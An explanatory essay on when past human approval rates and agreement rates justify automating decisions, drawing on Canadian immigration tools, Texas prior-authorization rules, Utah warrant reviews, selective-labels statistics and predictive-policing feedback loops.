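# Using Past Human Decisions to Justify Automation: When the Inference Holds and When It Fails

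## The argument from past approvals

Banks, employers, hospitals, insurers and immigration departments decide large numbers of similar cases, and they usually keep records of what their staff decided. When one of these organisations considers automating a type of decision, the main argument is often that staff have approved nearly every case of this kind, so the cases are routine and software can approve the next ones. In another version, someone trains a model on the old files, finds that it gives the same answers as the staff, and concludes that it can do their job. Both versions use past human decisions as evidence of how good future automated decisions will be.

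A *decision archive* is the stored record of past cases and what people decided about them. The *approval rate* is the share of those cases that people approved. The *agreement rate* is the share of cases in which a model or rule gives the same answer as a human decision-maker. An *outcome* is what happened after the decision, such as whether the borrower repaid, the new employee did the job well, or the patient recovered. Approval and agreement rates can both be very high while outcomes are bad, because both rates measure only decisions.

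### How organisations use the argument

*Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), describes a tool for visitor records, which let people extend a stay in Canada. The tool approves eligibility in the most routine cases, those an officer would be very likely to approve. The remaining applications go to an officer, who approves most of them too. Officers still run the security and criminal checks on every applicant and make the final decision. Officers wrote some of the tool's rules, and machine learning on earlier files produced the others. To check its tools, IRCC compares their results with those of applications that got a full human review. Human approval therefore defines which cases are routine, supplies training data, and serves as the test. Past approval can also count as a fact about the individual applicant.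 IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives the example of a routine application from someone whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.

Texas insurance law relies on the same inference from past approvals to less review, although no machine takes over the decisions. Health insurers often require doctors to get permission before a treatment, a step called prior authorization. According to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), doctors could earn an exemption for a given service once insurers had approved at least 90% of their requests for it over six months, and a new bill would extend that period to a year. The insurer can withdraw the exemption if a later review finds that fewer than 90% of the doctor's claims met the criteria for medical necessity. The medical news site MDedge reported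 testimony from the state's insurance department that only 3% of providers had met the standard for an exemption.

The Space Shuttle is an older example. In the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the physicist Richard Feynman observed that NASA's flight reviews often accepted a risk because an earlier flight had run the same risk without failing, and that the standards for certifying a flight gradually slackened. NASA even had outcomes to go on, since all 24 earlier flights had returned safely. But that record was weak evidence of safety, because working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and at that risk 24 safe returns in a row would happen about 79% of the time.

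### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. People approved nearly all past cases of this type.
2. Their approvals were right.
3. New cases resemble the old ones.
4. So a machine may approve new cases of this type.

Anyone with the archive can calculate the approval rate. To find out whether the approvals were right, someone has to compare the decisions with outcomes or have a second person decide the same cases independently.

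Whether new cases resemble old ones depends on who applies, under what rules and with what incentives, and automation itself can make them differ. IRCC keeps its tools' rules secret partly to prevent fraud, which makes sense only if some applicants would tailor their applications to the rules once they knew them. Human review of every file may also deter people from sending hopeless or dishonest requests, so part of a high approval rate may result from the review that the organisation proposes to drop.

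Even someone who grants all three premises should question "nearly all". Suppose an archive holds 10,000 requests, of which staff approved 9,700 and refused 300. A rule that approves every request without examining it would agree with the staff 97% of the time, but it would stop none of the 300 requests they refused. If the point of the review was to catch those requests, the rule is useless despite its high agreement rate.

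A more useful rule can even score lower. A rule that stops 200 of the 300 refused requests but also holds up 250 that staff approved would agree with staff on 9,450 approvals and 200 refusals, or 96.5% of requests. Judged by agreement rate, it would lose to the rule that stops nothing. This mistake dates back to at least 1884, when the American forecaster John Finley announced that his tornado forecasts were 96.6% correct and G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored about 98%. Reporting separately how many of the refused cases a rule catches avoids the mistake.

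That fix still uses the staff's decisions as the standard. Suppose 200 of the 9,700 approvals were mistakes. A model that matches the staff's decisions 100% of the time will repeat all 200 mistakes, which the archive lists as ordinary approvals.

### Three meanings of "routine"

People call a decision "routine" when they think it needs no individual judgement. The word can mean at least three things, and people who make the argument from past approvals switch between them.

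A decision may be *predictable*, meaning that someone who knows the facts on file can say in advance what the reviewer will decide. This is close to how economists use "routine". Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argued in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and complement them in "nonroutine" problem-solving and complex communication. A decision may be *undisputed*, meaning that competent reviewers who looked at the case properly would all decide it the same way. Or it may be *harmless if wrong*. Canada has an official version of this last sense in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire for government departments, which defines automated decisions with little to no impact as those whose effects are reversible and brief.

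A high approval rate is decent evidence that decisions are predictable but poor evidence that they are undisputed, because an archive normally holds only one person's decision on each case. The rate has no bearing on whether mistakes do harm.

Search warrants in Utah show that approvals can be easy to predict even when judges differ and some approvals are seriously mistaken. Police there apply for warrants through an electronic system, and a judge must find probable cause before approving a search. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analysed 33,465 applications that nearly 120 judges and magistrates reviewed between March 2017 and January 2020. Judges approved over 93% at the first attempt and over 98% eventually, so always predicting approval would rarely be wrong. Yet some judges were fifteen or twenty percentage points more likely to approve than colleagues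 in the same district, and some took seven times as long as others to review a warrant. The researchers also read a random sample of the affidavits, the officers' sworn statements, and found approved warrants that were unconstitutionally vague or rested on uncorroborated evidence. A mistaken warrant can do grave harm because it sends police into somebody's home.

The study does not show that most of the approvals were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that probable cause is a low standard and that affidavits are short. Officers may also submit only strong applications because they expect a judge to read them. Utah's judiciary told KSL NewsRadio that the study contained some inaccuracies. Still, a 98% approval rate would be a bad reason to let software sign warrants.

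IRCC deals with harm by letting its tools approve but never refuse. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), which covers two tools for work permits, states that the stakes of the decisions are very high and that the system makes assessments requiring judgement or discretion. Yet it rates the likely impact on applicants' rights, health and finances as "little to no", on the ground that the tools only sort applications and approve eligibility. That reasoning holds as long as a mistake could hurt only the applicant, since a wrongly approved applicant loses nothing. It doesn't apply to warrants, where a wrong approval harms the person whose home the police search. It applies only in part to loans, because a borrower who should have been turned down still has to repay.

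### What an archive holds and what it lacks

A typical archive contains the facts of each case as recorded, the decision, and sometimes the reasons. Reasons are probably recorded less fully for approvals than for refusals, since hardly anyone asks why they were approved. The Canadian rules that apply to the work-permit tools, for instance, call for a meaningful explanation when a decision denies a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action.

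Records of past decisions usually omit how the reviewer reached them. They rarely show how long she spent, whether she hesitated, or what she knew that the form had no field for. They also lack outcomes for the people she refused, since a bank cannot observe whether someone would have repaid a loan it never made. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

The Utah system is unusual because it logged when a judge opened each application and when the judge decided. The median time between the two was three minutes, and one application in ten took a minute or less. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) adds that the time judges spent barely rose with the length of the affidavit. De Figueiredo and his colleagues concluded that judges had skimmed, or had not read in full, at least half of the warrants they approved. Without the timestamps, the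 record would show only a 98% approval rate, which either careful or careless judges could have produced.

High approval figures can therefore be interpreted in opposite ways. IRCC treats a high likelihood of approval as a sign that a case needs less human attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic took the 97% as a sign that many users were approving requests by reflex.

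### Three forms of automation

How much this matters depends on how the software uses the archive. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan distinguish three forms of automation in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning.

In the simplest kind of automation, programmers translate existing rules into code. A benefits agency turns its eligibility policy into software, or an employer writes a filter that rejects applicants who lack a required qualification. This needs no archive of past decisions, because the authority for each decision comes from the rule. It typically fails because the code has bugs, programmers guess what a vague policy means, or forms have no place for an important fact. Barocas and his co-authors describe an assessor for a state care programme who accurately recorded that an amputee had no foot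 problems.

Another form of automation uses a learning algorithm to find a pattern that reproduces past decisions people made by feel rather than by written rule. One example is software that learns to grade essays from teachers' grades. This form depends completely on past decisions, because they are both the training data and the measure of success. The model can repeat the prejudices and mistakes of the people it copies. It can also overlook things they would consider. An essay grader that rewards sophisticated vocabulary may match teachers' grades quite well, since good writers tend to have large vocabularies, without checking whether the essay makes sense.

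The remaining form predicts an outcome. A lender fits a model to the repayment histories of earlier borrowers and lends to applicants who resemble those who repaid. The lender is learning from what happened, so it doesn't matter whether a loan officer would have agreed. Past decisions still affect the model, because only approved applicants have a repayment history. Some models that seem to predict outcomes actually copy human judgments, because the only available measure of a "good" case is another person's opinion of it.

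The argument from past approvals fits the copying form best, but organisations also use it for coded rules. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists a tool that approves the sponsor's part of private refugee sponsorships using only officers' rules, and one for spouses and partners overseas that also uses rules found through data analysis. Staff wrote every rule in the two work-permit tools, without machine learning, yet the department checks their quality by testing whether officers reach the same positive decisions. This check can catch a coding error but not a mistake that the officers and the rule share. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that coding a policy or copying past judgements makes decisions more consistent, but no better reasoned than the policy or judgements were.

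### The case for automating

Consistency is still valuable. Two people with identical applications can get different answers because they had different reviewers, as the spread among Utah's judges suggests, or because a reviewer's judgment varies from day to day. A fixed rule removes this variation, and a model trained on many reviewers' decisions tends to average out their quirks.

Delay does harm too. IRCC introduced the work-permit tools after processing times had grown beyond its service standards during the pandemic, and a late approval can hurt someone who is waiting to work. Delay can also hurt patients who need a prescription renewed, which Utah has begun to let an AI system do in some cases.

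If reviewers approve without reading, the record of their approvals is poor evidence that they were right, but removing the reviewers also does little harm. Someone could fairly argue for automation on that ground alone, without claiming that past approvals were correct. They would then have to show that software checks better than an inattentive person, and that automation is better than giving reviewers enough time to read.

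The strongest practical reason is that people can review the remaining cases more carefully. In *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, IRCC explains that automating routine applications lets officers concentrate on complex ones that need more judgement. If a tool approves 8,000 of the 10,000 requests in the earlier example, and staff would have refused none of those 8,000, then all 300 bad requests are among the remaining 2,000. Reviewers now find a bad request in about one of every seven files instead of one in 33, and with the same working hours they have five times as long for each file. These benefits depend on how well the tool sorts requests. An organisation can test part of this by running the tool on archived files that weren't used to build it and counting how many of the refused requests it would have approved.

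## What theory says a decision archive can show

An organisation that records outcomes can check its past approvals by counting how many of the approved cases went bad. That count is a fair description of those cases, but it is an unreliable forecast of how a machine would do, because staff could see information that the machine doesn't have, and because nobody knows what would have happened to the people staff refused.

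In this section, X stands for the facts recorded in a case file. U stands for *unrecorded information*, the facts that the human decision-maker used but that are missing from the archive, such as how an applicant came across in an interview. D is the human decision, approve or refuse, and Y is the outcome, good or bad. An archive normally holds X and D for everyone, but Y only for the people whom staff approved.

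### Two different failure rates

Anyone with the archive can calculate P(Y = bad | X, D = approve), the failure rate among people with a given file whom staff approved. But a machine that decides from the file alone will face everybody with that file, so the figure that matters is P(Y = bad | X). The two are related as follows:

P(bad | X) = P(approve | X) × P(bad | X, approve) + P(refuse | X) × P(bad | X, refuse)

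The archive supplies every term except the last, which is the failure rate that the refused people would have had.

Suppose 200 loan applicants have identical files, and a loan officer talks to each of them. Half explain clearly how they will repay, and 2 of these 100 would default. The other half are vague, and 30 of them would default. The officer lends only to the first group. The archive then shows a 2% default rate for this type of file, but if software lends to everyone with such a file, 32 of the 200 will default, or 16%. The low rate came partly from the conversation, which the archive does not record.

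In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) describe a mismatch between what someone training a model on approved cases wants to know and what the model estimates. The person wants to know how likely anyone is to fail, but the model estimates how likely failure is among people whom a human already expected to succeed.

The two rates are equal if, among people with the same file, the decision carries no further information about the outcome. Statisticians call this *missing at random*. It holds when reviewers use only what is in the file, or when anything else that sways them, such as their mood, is unrelated to the outcome. When it fails, the error can go in either direction. For example, a reviewer who refuses sound applicants out of prejudice may leave the refused group safer than the approved one.

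### How wide the range can be

Suppose staff decided 1,000 applications. They approved 900, and 18 of those went wrong, a failure rate of 2%. Tested on the same 1,000 files, a proposed machine would approve the same 900 people plus 50 of the 100 whom staff refused, so its agreement rate with staff is 95%.

Nobody knows how those 50 would have turned out. If all had turned out well, the machine's failure rate would be 18 in 950, or 1.9%. If all had gone wrong, it would be 68 in 950, or 7.2%. The true rate could be anywhere in that range, and nothing in the archive narrows it.

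The width of this range equals the share of the machine's approvals that staff had refused, here 50 in 950, or 5.3 percentage points. A small amount of disagreement can matter a lot when failures are rare, and in this example it makes the worst case almost four times the best.

A bigger archive would reduce sampling error, but it wouldn't narrow the range caused by the missing outcomes if the machine still drew 5.3% of its approvals from people whom staff had refused. With 900 approved cases, the 95% confidence interval around the 2% failure rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%, and with 90,000 it would run from 1.9% to 2.1%.

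*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an extreme example in which even unlimited data can't show which of two predictors is better. Outcomes are visible for a quarter of the population, split evenly between 0 and 1. One predictor always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1. The archive would look the same whether the hidden outcomes were all 0 or all 1. If they are all 0, the first predictor is wrong in 12.5% of cases and the second in 87.5%. If they are all 1, the figures swap.

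The best case of 1.9% is hard to believe without further argument. The machine approves the 50 extra people based on their files, but a person turned them down. Some of those refusals were probably mistakes, but others may have been based on something not in the file.

The range disappears if the machine approves nobody whom staff refused. If it had approved 600 of the 900 and none of the 100, anyone could count its failures exactly. This is a good reason to start with a cautious tool that approves only the clearest cases. But to show that a tool approves nobody whom staff refused, its developers have to run it on the refused files too. If they test it only on approved files, they leave out every case whose outcome is unknown.

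### What assumptions can add

Economists have studied missing outcomes for decades. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) covers what an archive can establish at two extremes. With no assumptions about why some outcomes are missing, the archive gives a range of possible answers. It gives a single answer if we assume that outcomes are missing at random and that every type of case had a real chance of approval.

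Liu and colleagues ask whether an organisation could replace its algorithm with one that is more accurate for each of two groups of people and no less fair between them. Sometimes the archive is enough to answer this, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. When it shows that the current algorithm is not among the best available, they can construct a single replacement that does better under every possible set of missing outcomes. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions, with accuracy measured by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how close the two groups' approval rates are.

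Comparing two machines can be easier than measuring either one's failure rate. Suppose both approve the same 50 people whom staff refused, and differ only over people whom staff approved. Neither machine's failure rate is known, because the archive has no outcomes for those 50 people. But they add the same number of failures to each machine's total, so the outcomes of the people whom staff approved are enough to work out which machine has fewer failures.

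An analyst can take a middle position between assuming nothing and assuming that outcomes are missing at random by limiting how much the refused people, whose outcomes are hidden, might differ from the rest. Mansouri sets this limit with a number, Γ (gamma). Among people with the same recorded facts, the odds of a bad outcome for the refused can be anywhere from 1/Γ to Γ times the odds for the rest. Setting Γ to 1 means assuming that outcomes are missing at random.

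The machine in the earlier example approved 50 extra people. If approved people with files like theirs failed 2% of the time, then with Γ = 2 the failure rate of the 50 is between about 1% and 4%, and the machine's overall rate is between 1.9% and 2.1%. With Γ = 10, the 50 could fail up to 17% of the time, and the overall rate could reach 2.8%. Both overall ranges are far narrower than the earlier range of 1.9% to 7.2%.

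This result depends entirely on the assumption, which the archive can't supply. In the example of the loan officer's conversations, the odds of default were 2 to 98 among the people she approved and 30 to 70 among those she refused, or 21 times as high. An analyst who had picked Γ = 10 as a generous allowance would have reported a range that excluded the true value. Mansouri treats Γ as a declared scenario that needs support from knowledge of the field or from extra outcome data.

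Collecting some of the missing outcomes is more reliable, and it helps to choose them well. Mansouri ranks hidden cases by how much each would reduce the uncertainty per unit of cost. The most useful cases are those whose outcomes are hard to predict and would change the measured loss a lot. He tested this on loans with known repayments by hiding some of them. Recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty at a fixed loss threshold, while recovering the same number at random removed 16%.

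An organization can look up a missing outcome only if that outcome exists somewhere. A hospital may not know what happened to a patient who went elsewhere for later care, but it can find out by linking records. If a bank refused a loan, there is no repayment record. The bank can guess whether the applicant would have repaid, using methods called reject inference, or it can lend to some of the people it would normally refuse and see what happens.

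### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Reviewers differ in how readily they approve, so one may approve the kind of case that another refuses. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses this difference to test models, with a method called *contraction*. One of its examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant will return for the next hearing only if the judge releases him. Lakkaraju and colleagues tried the method on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice.

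Suppose an office randomly assigns 1,000 applications to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 900, of which 45 go bad. The strict officer approves 700, of which 21 go bad. The office wants to know whether a model that approved 70% of applicants would do better than the strict officer. It takes the lenient officer's 900 approvals, which all have known outcomes, and removes the 200 that the model rates as riskiest. This leaves 700, as many as the strict officer approved. If 14 of them went bad, the model appears to do better than the strict officer, and the office can make this comparison without guessing any missing outcomes.

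The random assignment matters because otherwise the lenient officer might have had easier cases. Less obviously, the model has benefited from the lenient officer's 100 refusals. This doesn't affect the comparison if the model would have refused the same 100 people. But suppose the model, choosing from all 1,000 files, would have included 40 of those people in its 700. The office then has outcomes for only 660 of the model's choices. If 13 of those went bad, the model's total could be anything from 13 to 53, and it may well have done worse than the strict officer. The office can check for this problem without any outcomes, by counting how many of the 100 the model would approve.

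Contraction also can't test a model that approves a larger share of people than the most lenient reviewer did, which in this example is 90%. An organisation that wants to exceed that rate will need other evidence.

Differences in leniency also show how risky the borderline cases are. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict officer would, her 200 extra approvals account for the 24 extra failures. That is a failure rate of 12%, compared with 5% for all her approvals. The people even she refused may be riskier still. If an organisation approved slightly more people and expected only 5% of the additional approvals to fail, it would probably be far too optimistic.

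*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) makes this kind of reasoning more rigorous by treating the choice of reviewer as an *instrumental variable*, an economist's term for something that changes the decision but is not otherwise connected to the outcome. Random assignment of reviewers fits this definition well. The paper then works out when the archive is enough to determine a model's error rate.

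The same comparison can show that an officer used information missing from the file. If both officers used only the file, then among people with the same file, the strict officer's approvals should fail about as often as the lenient officer's. If the strict officer's approvals fail clearly less often, she was using something that the file lacks. Equal rates don't prove that both used only the file, because two officers who use the same unrecorded fact in the same way would also have equal rates.

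### When reviewers all agree

Comparing reviewers doesn't help with cases that all of them refuse. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, so a model's training data may include no such defendants if it covers only people who were released. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the standard corrections for missing data fail in these cases. A common correction gives extra weight to approved people who were unlikely to be approved. Someone with a 20% chance of approval counts five times, to stand in for similar people who were refused. This can't work for people with no chance of approval, because nobody like them was approved.

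One way to fill in missing outcomes is to treat agreement among experts as knowledge. Researchers fit a model that predicts the human decision and look for types of case that people almost never approve. They then assign those cases the outcome the experts evidently expected. In lending, this would mean recording a default for every applicant of a type that all loan officers refuse.

One test of filling in missing outcomes used data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, limited to the first referral for each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the authorities removed the child from the home within two years. Call workers there decide which reports to investigate, and the data lacked outcomes for the rest. Filling them in did not change the model's overall accuracy, probably because there were few reports that workers were almost certain to dismiss.

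The researchers then altered the data so that many more reports were dismissed, always correctly. A model trained only on the visible outcomes now did badly on the dismissed reports, and the usual accuracy test didn't reveal this because it also used only visible outcomes. This is good evidence that a model can fail unnoticed on cases that people always screen out, but not that real call workers are right when they agree, because the researchers built that into the data.

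An archive usually holds only one person's decision on each case, so agreement among reviewers has to be inferred. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) infers it from how predictable the decisions are. If an office assigns cases at random and a well-calibrated model gives a type of case a 95% chance of approval, the reviewers as a group approve that type about 95% of the time. If the assignment isn't random, the pattern might come from one reviewer who handles all such cases. The paper therefore also estimates how much the prediction would change if one reviewer's decisions counted for more. If the prediction barely changes whichever reviewer is given more weight, it is based on many people's decisions.

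That can turn evidence that decisions are predictable into evidence that they are undisputed, but undisputed decisions can still be wrong. The researchers acknowledge that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the archive alone can't rule this out. Haste can also produce agreement. A model could predict with great confidence that Utah's judges would approve most types of search warrant, but it would be a mistake to treat that as expert consensus because the judges spent so little time reading.

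Another option is to ask experts what would have happened in the cases with no known outcome. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for patients whose chances of neurological recovery are uncertain and whose treatment ended before it was clear whether they would recover. It scores models separately on patients with known outcomes and on patients with only the experts' guesses. The guesses are imperfect, but scoring them separately shows how much of a model's apparent accuracy depends on them.

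Outcomes can also mislead, and human decisions are sometimes more informative. A hotline worker wants to know whether a child is at risk, and removal from the home is only one sign of that. De-Arteaga and colleagues found reports that hotline workers treated as high-risk but that a model trained to predict removals did not rate as high-risk. They also note that a social worker's visit may make a child safer. If so, a low rate of harm among visited families would be a poor reason to stop the visits.

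### When training on biased decisions reverses the bias

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on the records of prejudiced decision-makers can reverse their prejudice, contrary to the common assumption that the model will copy it. In the paper's main example, police officers search a pedestrian when the chance of finding contraband, given everything they can see, exceeds a threshold. Biased officers use a lower threshold for African Americans. A data scientist then trains a model on the searches to predict who is carrying contraband.

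Rambachan and Roth prove that as officers become more biased against African Americans, the model's predictions for African Americans fall or stay the same, while its predictions for white people don't change. Officers with a low threshold search many people who don't look especially suspicious, and these searches mostly find nothing. In the extreme case, they search every African American, so the data for that group contain no selection. White people are still searched only if something about them looks suspicious, so the model overestimates the risk for white people in general.

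The result extends to hiring, where the bias takes the form of a higher bar. Suppose 100 majority and 100 minority applicants have identical files. In each group, 50 interview strongly and would succeed in the job 90% of the time, and the other 50 would succeed 70% of the time, so the true success rate is 80% in both groups. A biased manager hires all of the majority applicants but only the 50 strongest minority applicants. What a model learns from the records depends on what its developers ask it to predict:

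| What the model predicts | Majority applicants | Minority applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Success, using only the people hired | 80% | 90% |
| The manager's decision to hire | 100% | 50% |
| Success, counting everyone not hired as a failure | 80% | 45% |

Only the first model reverses the bias. The second reproduces it by copying the manager, and the third reproduces it by assuming that the applicants the manager refused would have failed. Filling in missing outcomes from expert agreement carries the same risk if the experts agree because they share a prejudice.

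Rambachan and Roth's result holds only under several conditions. The outcome must be visible only for the people selected, and the decision-maker must have useful information that the data lack. The bias must work like a different threshold for one group, applied to otherwise accurate judgments. Bias that comes from stereotypes, or from judging one group less accurately than another, may have other effects. The outcome must be free of bias, which rules out cases where an officer plants evidence or a manager gives minority employees unfairly low ratings. Finally, the developers must train only on cases with known outcomes and not correct for the missing cases.

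Reversal doesn't make the model accurate. In the table, the first model overrates minority applicants by ten percentage points because it predicts that all of them will succeed at the same rate as the few who met a higher standard. An employer who used it would be correcting one distortion with another, and could not tell from the archive whether the two were the same size.

### How much a clean record proves

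Organisations often want to automate decisions in which failures are very rare, and their checks may have found none. The failure rate could still be above zero, and a simple rule gives how high it could be.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make a record with no failures less likely still. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a limit of almost exactly 3/n when n is large.

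With 3,000 checked cases and no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. A machine with that failure rate would make 1,000 bad decisions in every million. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would require checking 300,000 cases and finding no failures. A single failure in n checked cases raises the limit to about 4.7/n. The Space Shuttle's 24 safe flights, taken alone, were compatible with a failure rate of nearly 12% per flight.

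Here n is the number of cases checked, either against outcomes or by a careful second review. For an insurer that has checked 3,000 of the million approvals it has on file, n is 3,000. If reviewers catch only 60% of the failures in the cases they check, the limit rises from 3/n to 5/n, or from 0.1% to about 0.17% for this insurer.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose the 3,000 cases are claims from 100 clinics, and a dishonest clinic falsifies all its claims. Then the insurer has in effect checked only 100 clinics, and as many as 3% of clinics could be dishonest.

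Losses may be large even when the failure rate is low, since one fraudulent payment can cost more than a thousand small errors. Mansouri therefore studies the average loss among the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. This average is harder to estimate than a failure rate, and the error in the estimate grows as the group of worst cases gets smaller.

### Conditions for a valid inference

If the conditions below hold, an organisation can use its archive to predict how well a machine will decide. If the first holds strictly, so that the machine approves nobody whom staff refused, the second and third matter much less.

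1. The machine approves few cases that staff refused. To test this, run it on archived files that nobody used to build it, including the refused ones. Count every staff refusal that it would approve as a failure, and see whether the resulting failure rate is still acceptable.
2. Staff approved at least some cases of every type that the machine will approve. A model of the staff's decisions will show which types had almost no chance of approval, and people should go on deciding those.
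3. Among cases with the same file, the staff's decisions carry no extra information about the outcome. If the organisation assigns cases at random, it can compare the failure rates of strict and lenient reviewers on similar files. A stronger test is to approve a random sample of the cases that staff would refuse and follow them up, where a bad result would do little harm.
4. The recorded outcome captures the harm that the review is meant to prevent. Take cases that are known to have gone badly, for instance from complaints or investigations, and see how many of them the archive lists as good.
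5. Staff were right to approve the cases they approved. Where the archive has no reliable outcomes, this calls for a *random audit*, in which people fully review cases picked at random, including those that the machine would approve alone. The auditors should not know the original decision. Adding some *planted test cases*, which the organisation knows to be bad, will show how many failures the auditors miss.
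6. Enough independent cases have been through such a check. If the highest acceptable failure rate is p, a clean record needs at least 3/p of them, and more if the auditors miss some failures.
7. New cases resemble the archived ones, and dropping the human review doesn't change how they turn out. Comparing new files with old ones will reveal some differences, but not a change in honesty that leaves the files looking the same. To detect that, the organisation can let a random part of the new cases skip human review and compare their outcomes with the rest. It also has to keep auditing after launch, including cases that the machine turns down, because by then the machine's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, the situation that *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyses.

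## Models and simulations of feedback loops

Once a machine makes decisions, it affects the records that its owners will later use to judge or retrain it. This *feedback loop* can arise in three ways. The organisation may see outcomes only for the people the machine approves. Applicants and patients may behave or fare differently because of what the machine predicts about them. Or staff may follow the machine's suggestions, so that new records of human decisions partly reflect those suggestions.

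Most research on these loops consists of proofs and simulations. They show how a loop can start and what would stop it, but they can't show how often loops occur in real organisations.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Suppose a lender approves a group of applicants only while its estimate of the group's failure rate is below 10%. The true rate is 6%, so it ought to keep lending. But 3 of the first 25 loans fail, which is 12%, and the lender stops. With a true rate of 6%, 3 or more of 25 loans will fail about 19% of the time. Since the lender makes no more loans to this group, it gets no new data about them, and its estimate stays at 12% indefinitely.

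The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the true rate were 14%, the lender would see two or fewer failures in the first 25 loans about 30% of the time, and would keep lending. Each further loan would add evidence, and the estimate would eventually rise above 10%. Across many groups, then, mistakes of excessive caution accumulate. If the lender dealt with 100 groups that all had a true rate of 6%, it would shut out about 19 of them at this first check, and its later records would contain no evidence of the error.

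The remedy is *random exploration*, approving at random some people whom the system would refuse. If 1,000 people from the group apply each year and the lender approves 100 of them at random, about 6 of those loans will fail, and the lender will probably start lending to the group again. It should judge the group on the new loans alone, because it ran the test only after an unusually bad result. If the group's true failure rate had been 14%, about 14 of the 100 loans would have failed. A lender can probably afford those losses, but a court could hardly approve search warrants at random.

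Retraining on approved applicants does not replace exploration. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Giovani Valdrighi and colleagues construct a case in which every applicant would repay. Nine in ten applicants are of a common type and the rest are of a rare type. The model has one adjustable number, which raises the score of the rare type by as much as it lowers the score of the common type. With outcomes for everybody, training would set this number to zero, and the lender would approve everyone. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender refuses the common type and sees only the rare type, who all repay. Retraining then pushes the number as high as it will go. The model ends up assigning the highest default risk it can to 90% of applicants, though all of them would repay. The model is very crude, but the example shows that the loop can cause harm even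 if nobody reacts to the system.

### The policing urn

A system can also go wrong by directing more searches to places where it has already found something. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to allocate patrols. The paper's model is an urn of red and black balls, which stand for the crimes recorded in two neighbourhoods. Each day a police officer draws a ball, visits the neighbourhood of that colour and puts the ball back. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of the same colour.

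The model assumes, favourably to the police, that officers who visit a neighbourhood find crime at its true rate, so the records contain no prejudice. The basic version uses only counts of the crimes that officers find, and a neighbourhood without a patrol adds nothing to the urn.

Ensign and colleagues prove that the mix of balls in the urn still doesn't come to match the relative crime rates. If the two neighbourhoods have equal rates, the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the share of patrols going to the second approaches 100%. The aim was to divide patrols in proportion to crime, which would have sent about 52% of them there.

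"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" simulates patrols with an urn model, in which each crime police discover in an area makes the model more likely to send them back there. One simulation used police records and estimates of drug use from Oakland, California, to compare the two areas with the most recorded incidents. The estimated crime rates implied sending 56.7% of patrols to the first area, but the model eventually sent all of them there. Adding crimes reported by residents brought the split closer to 56.7% but didn't fully correct it.

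An insurer could create the same loop by choosing claims for full review based on where earlier reviews found fraud. An immigration department could do so by giving more scrutiny to nationalities it has often refused, as campaigners said a UK visa-sorting tool did.

Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data by discarding some of the records from places that the police visit often. Suppose the police visit one neighbourhood on 90 days and another on 10, and each visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime. On average they record 9 crimes in the first and 1 in the second, although crime is equally common in both. If they then discard each record from the first with a probability of 90%, and each record from the second with a probability of 10%, they keep an average of 0.9 from each. With this correction, the simulated urns settled at the right shares. The researchers also tried it on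 PredPol, a commercial policing system, whose predictions then fluctuated around the right shares.

In the 100-day example, the correction throws away 82% of the records. Giving less weight to records from heavily patrolled places would waste less data. Both methods require the organisation to know how likely the system was to send patrols to each place. Neither works where that probability is zero, as with the reweighting of approved applicants. Ensign and colleagues warn that their correction may fail if recorded crime doesn't follow true crime, and there is considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

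### Predictions that change the outcome

So far, the system has affected only which outcomes people see, but it can also change the outcomes themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges higher interest to borrowers who seem likely to default. The higher interest makes them more likely to default. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences what it predicts.

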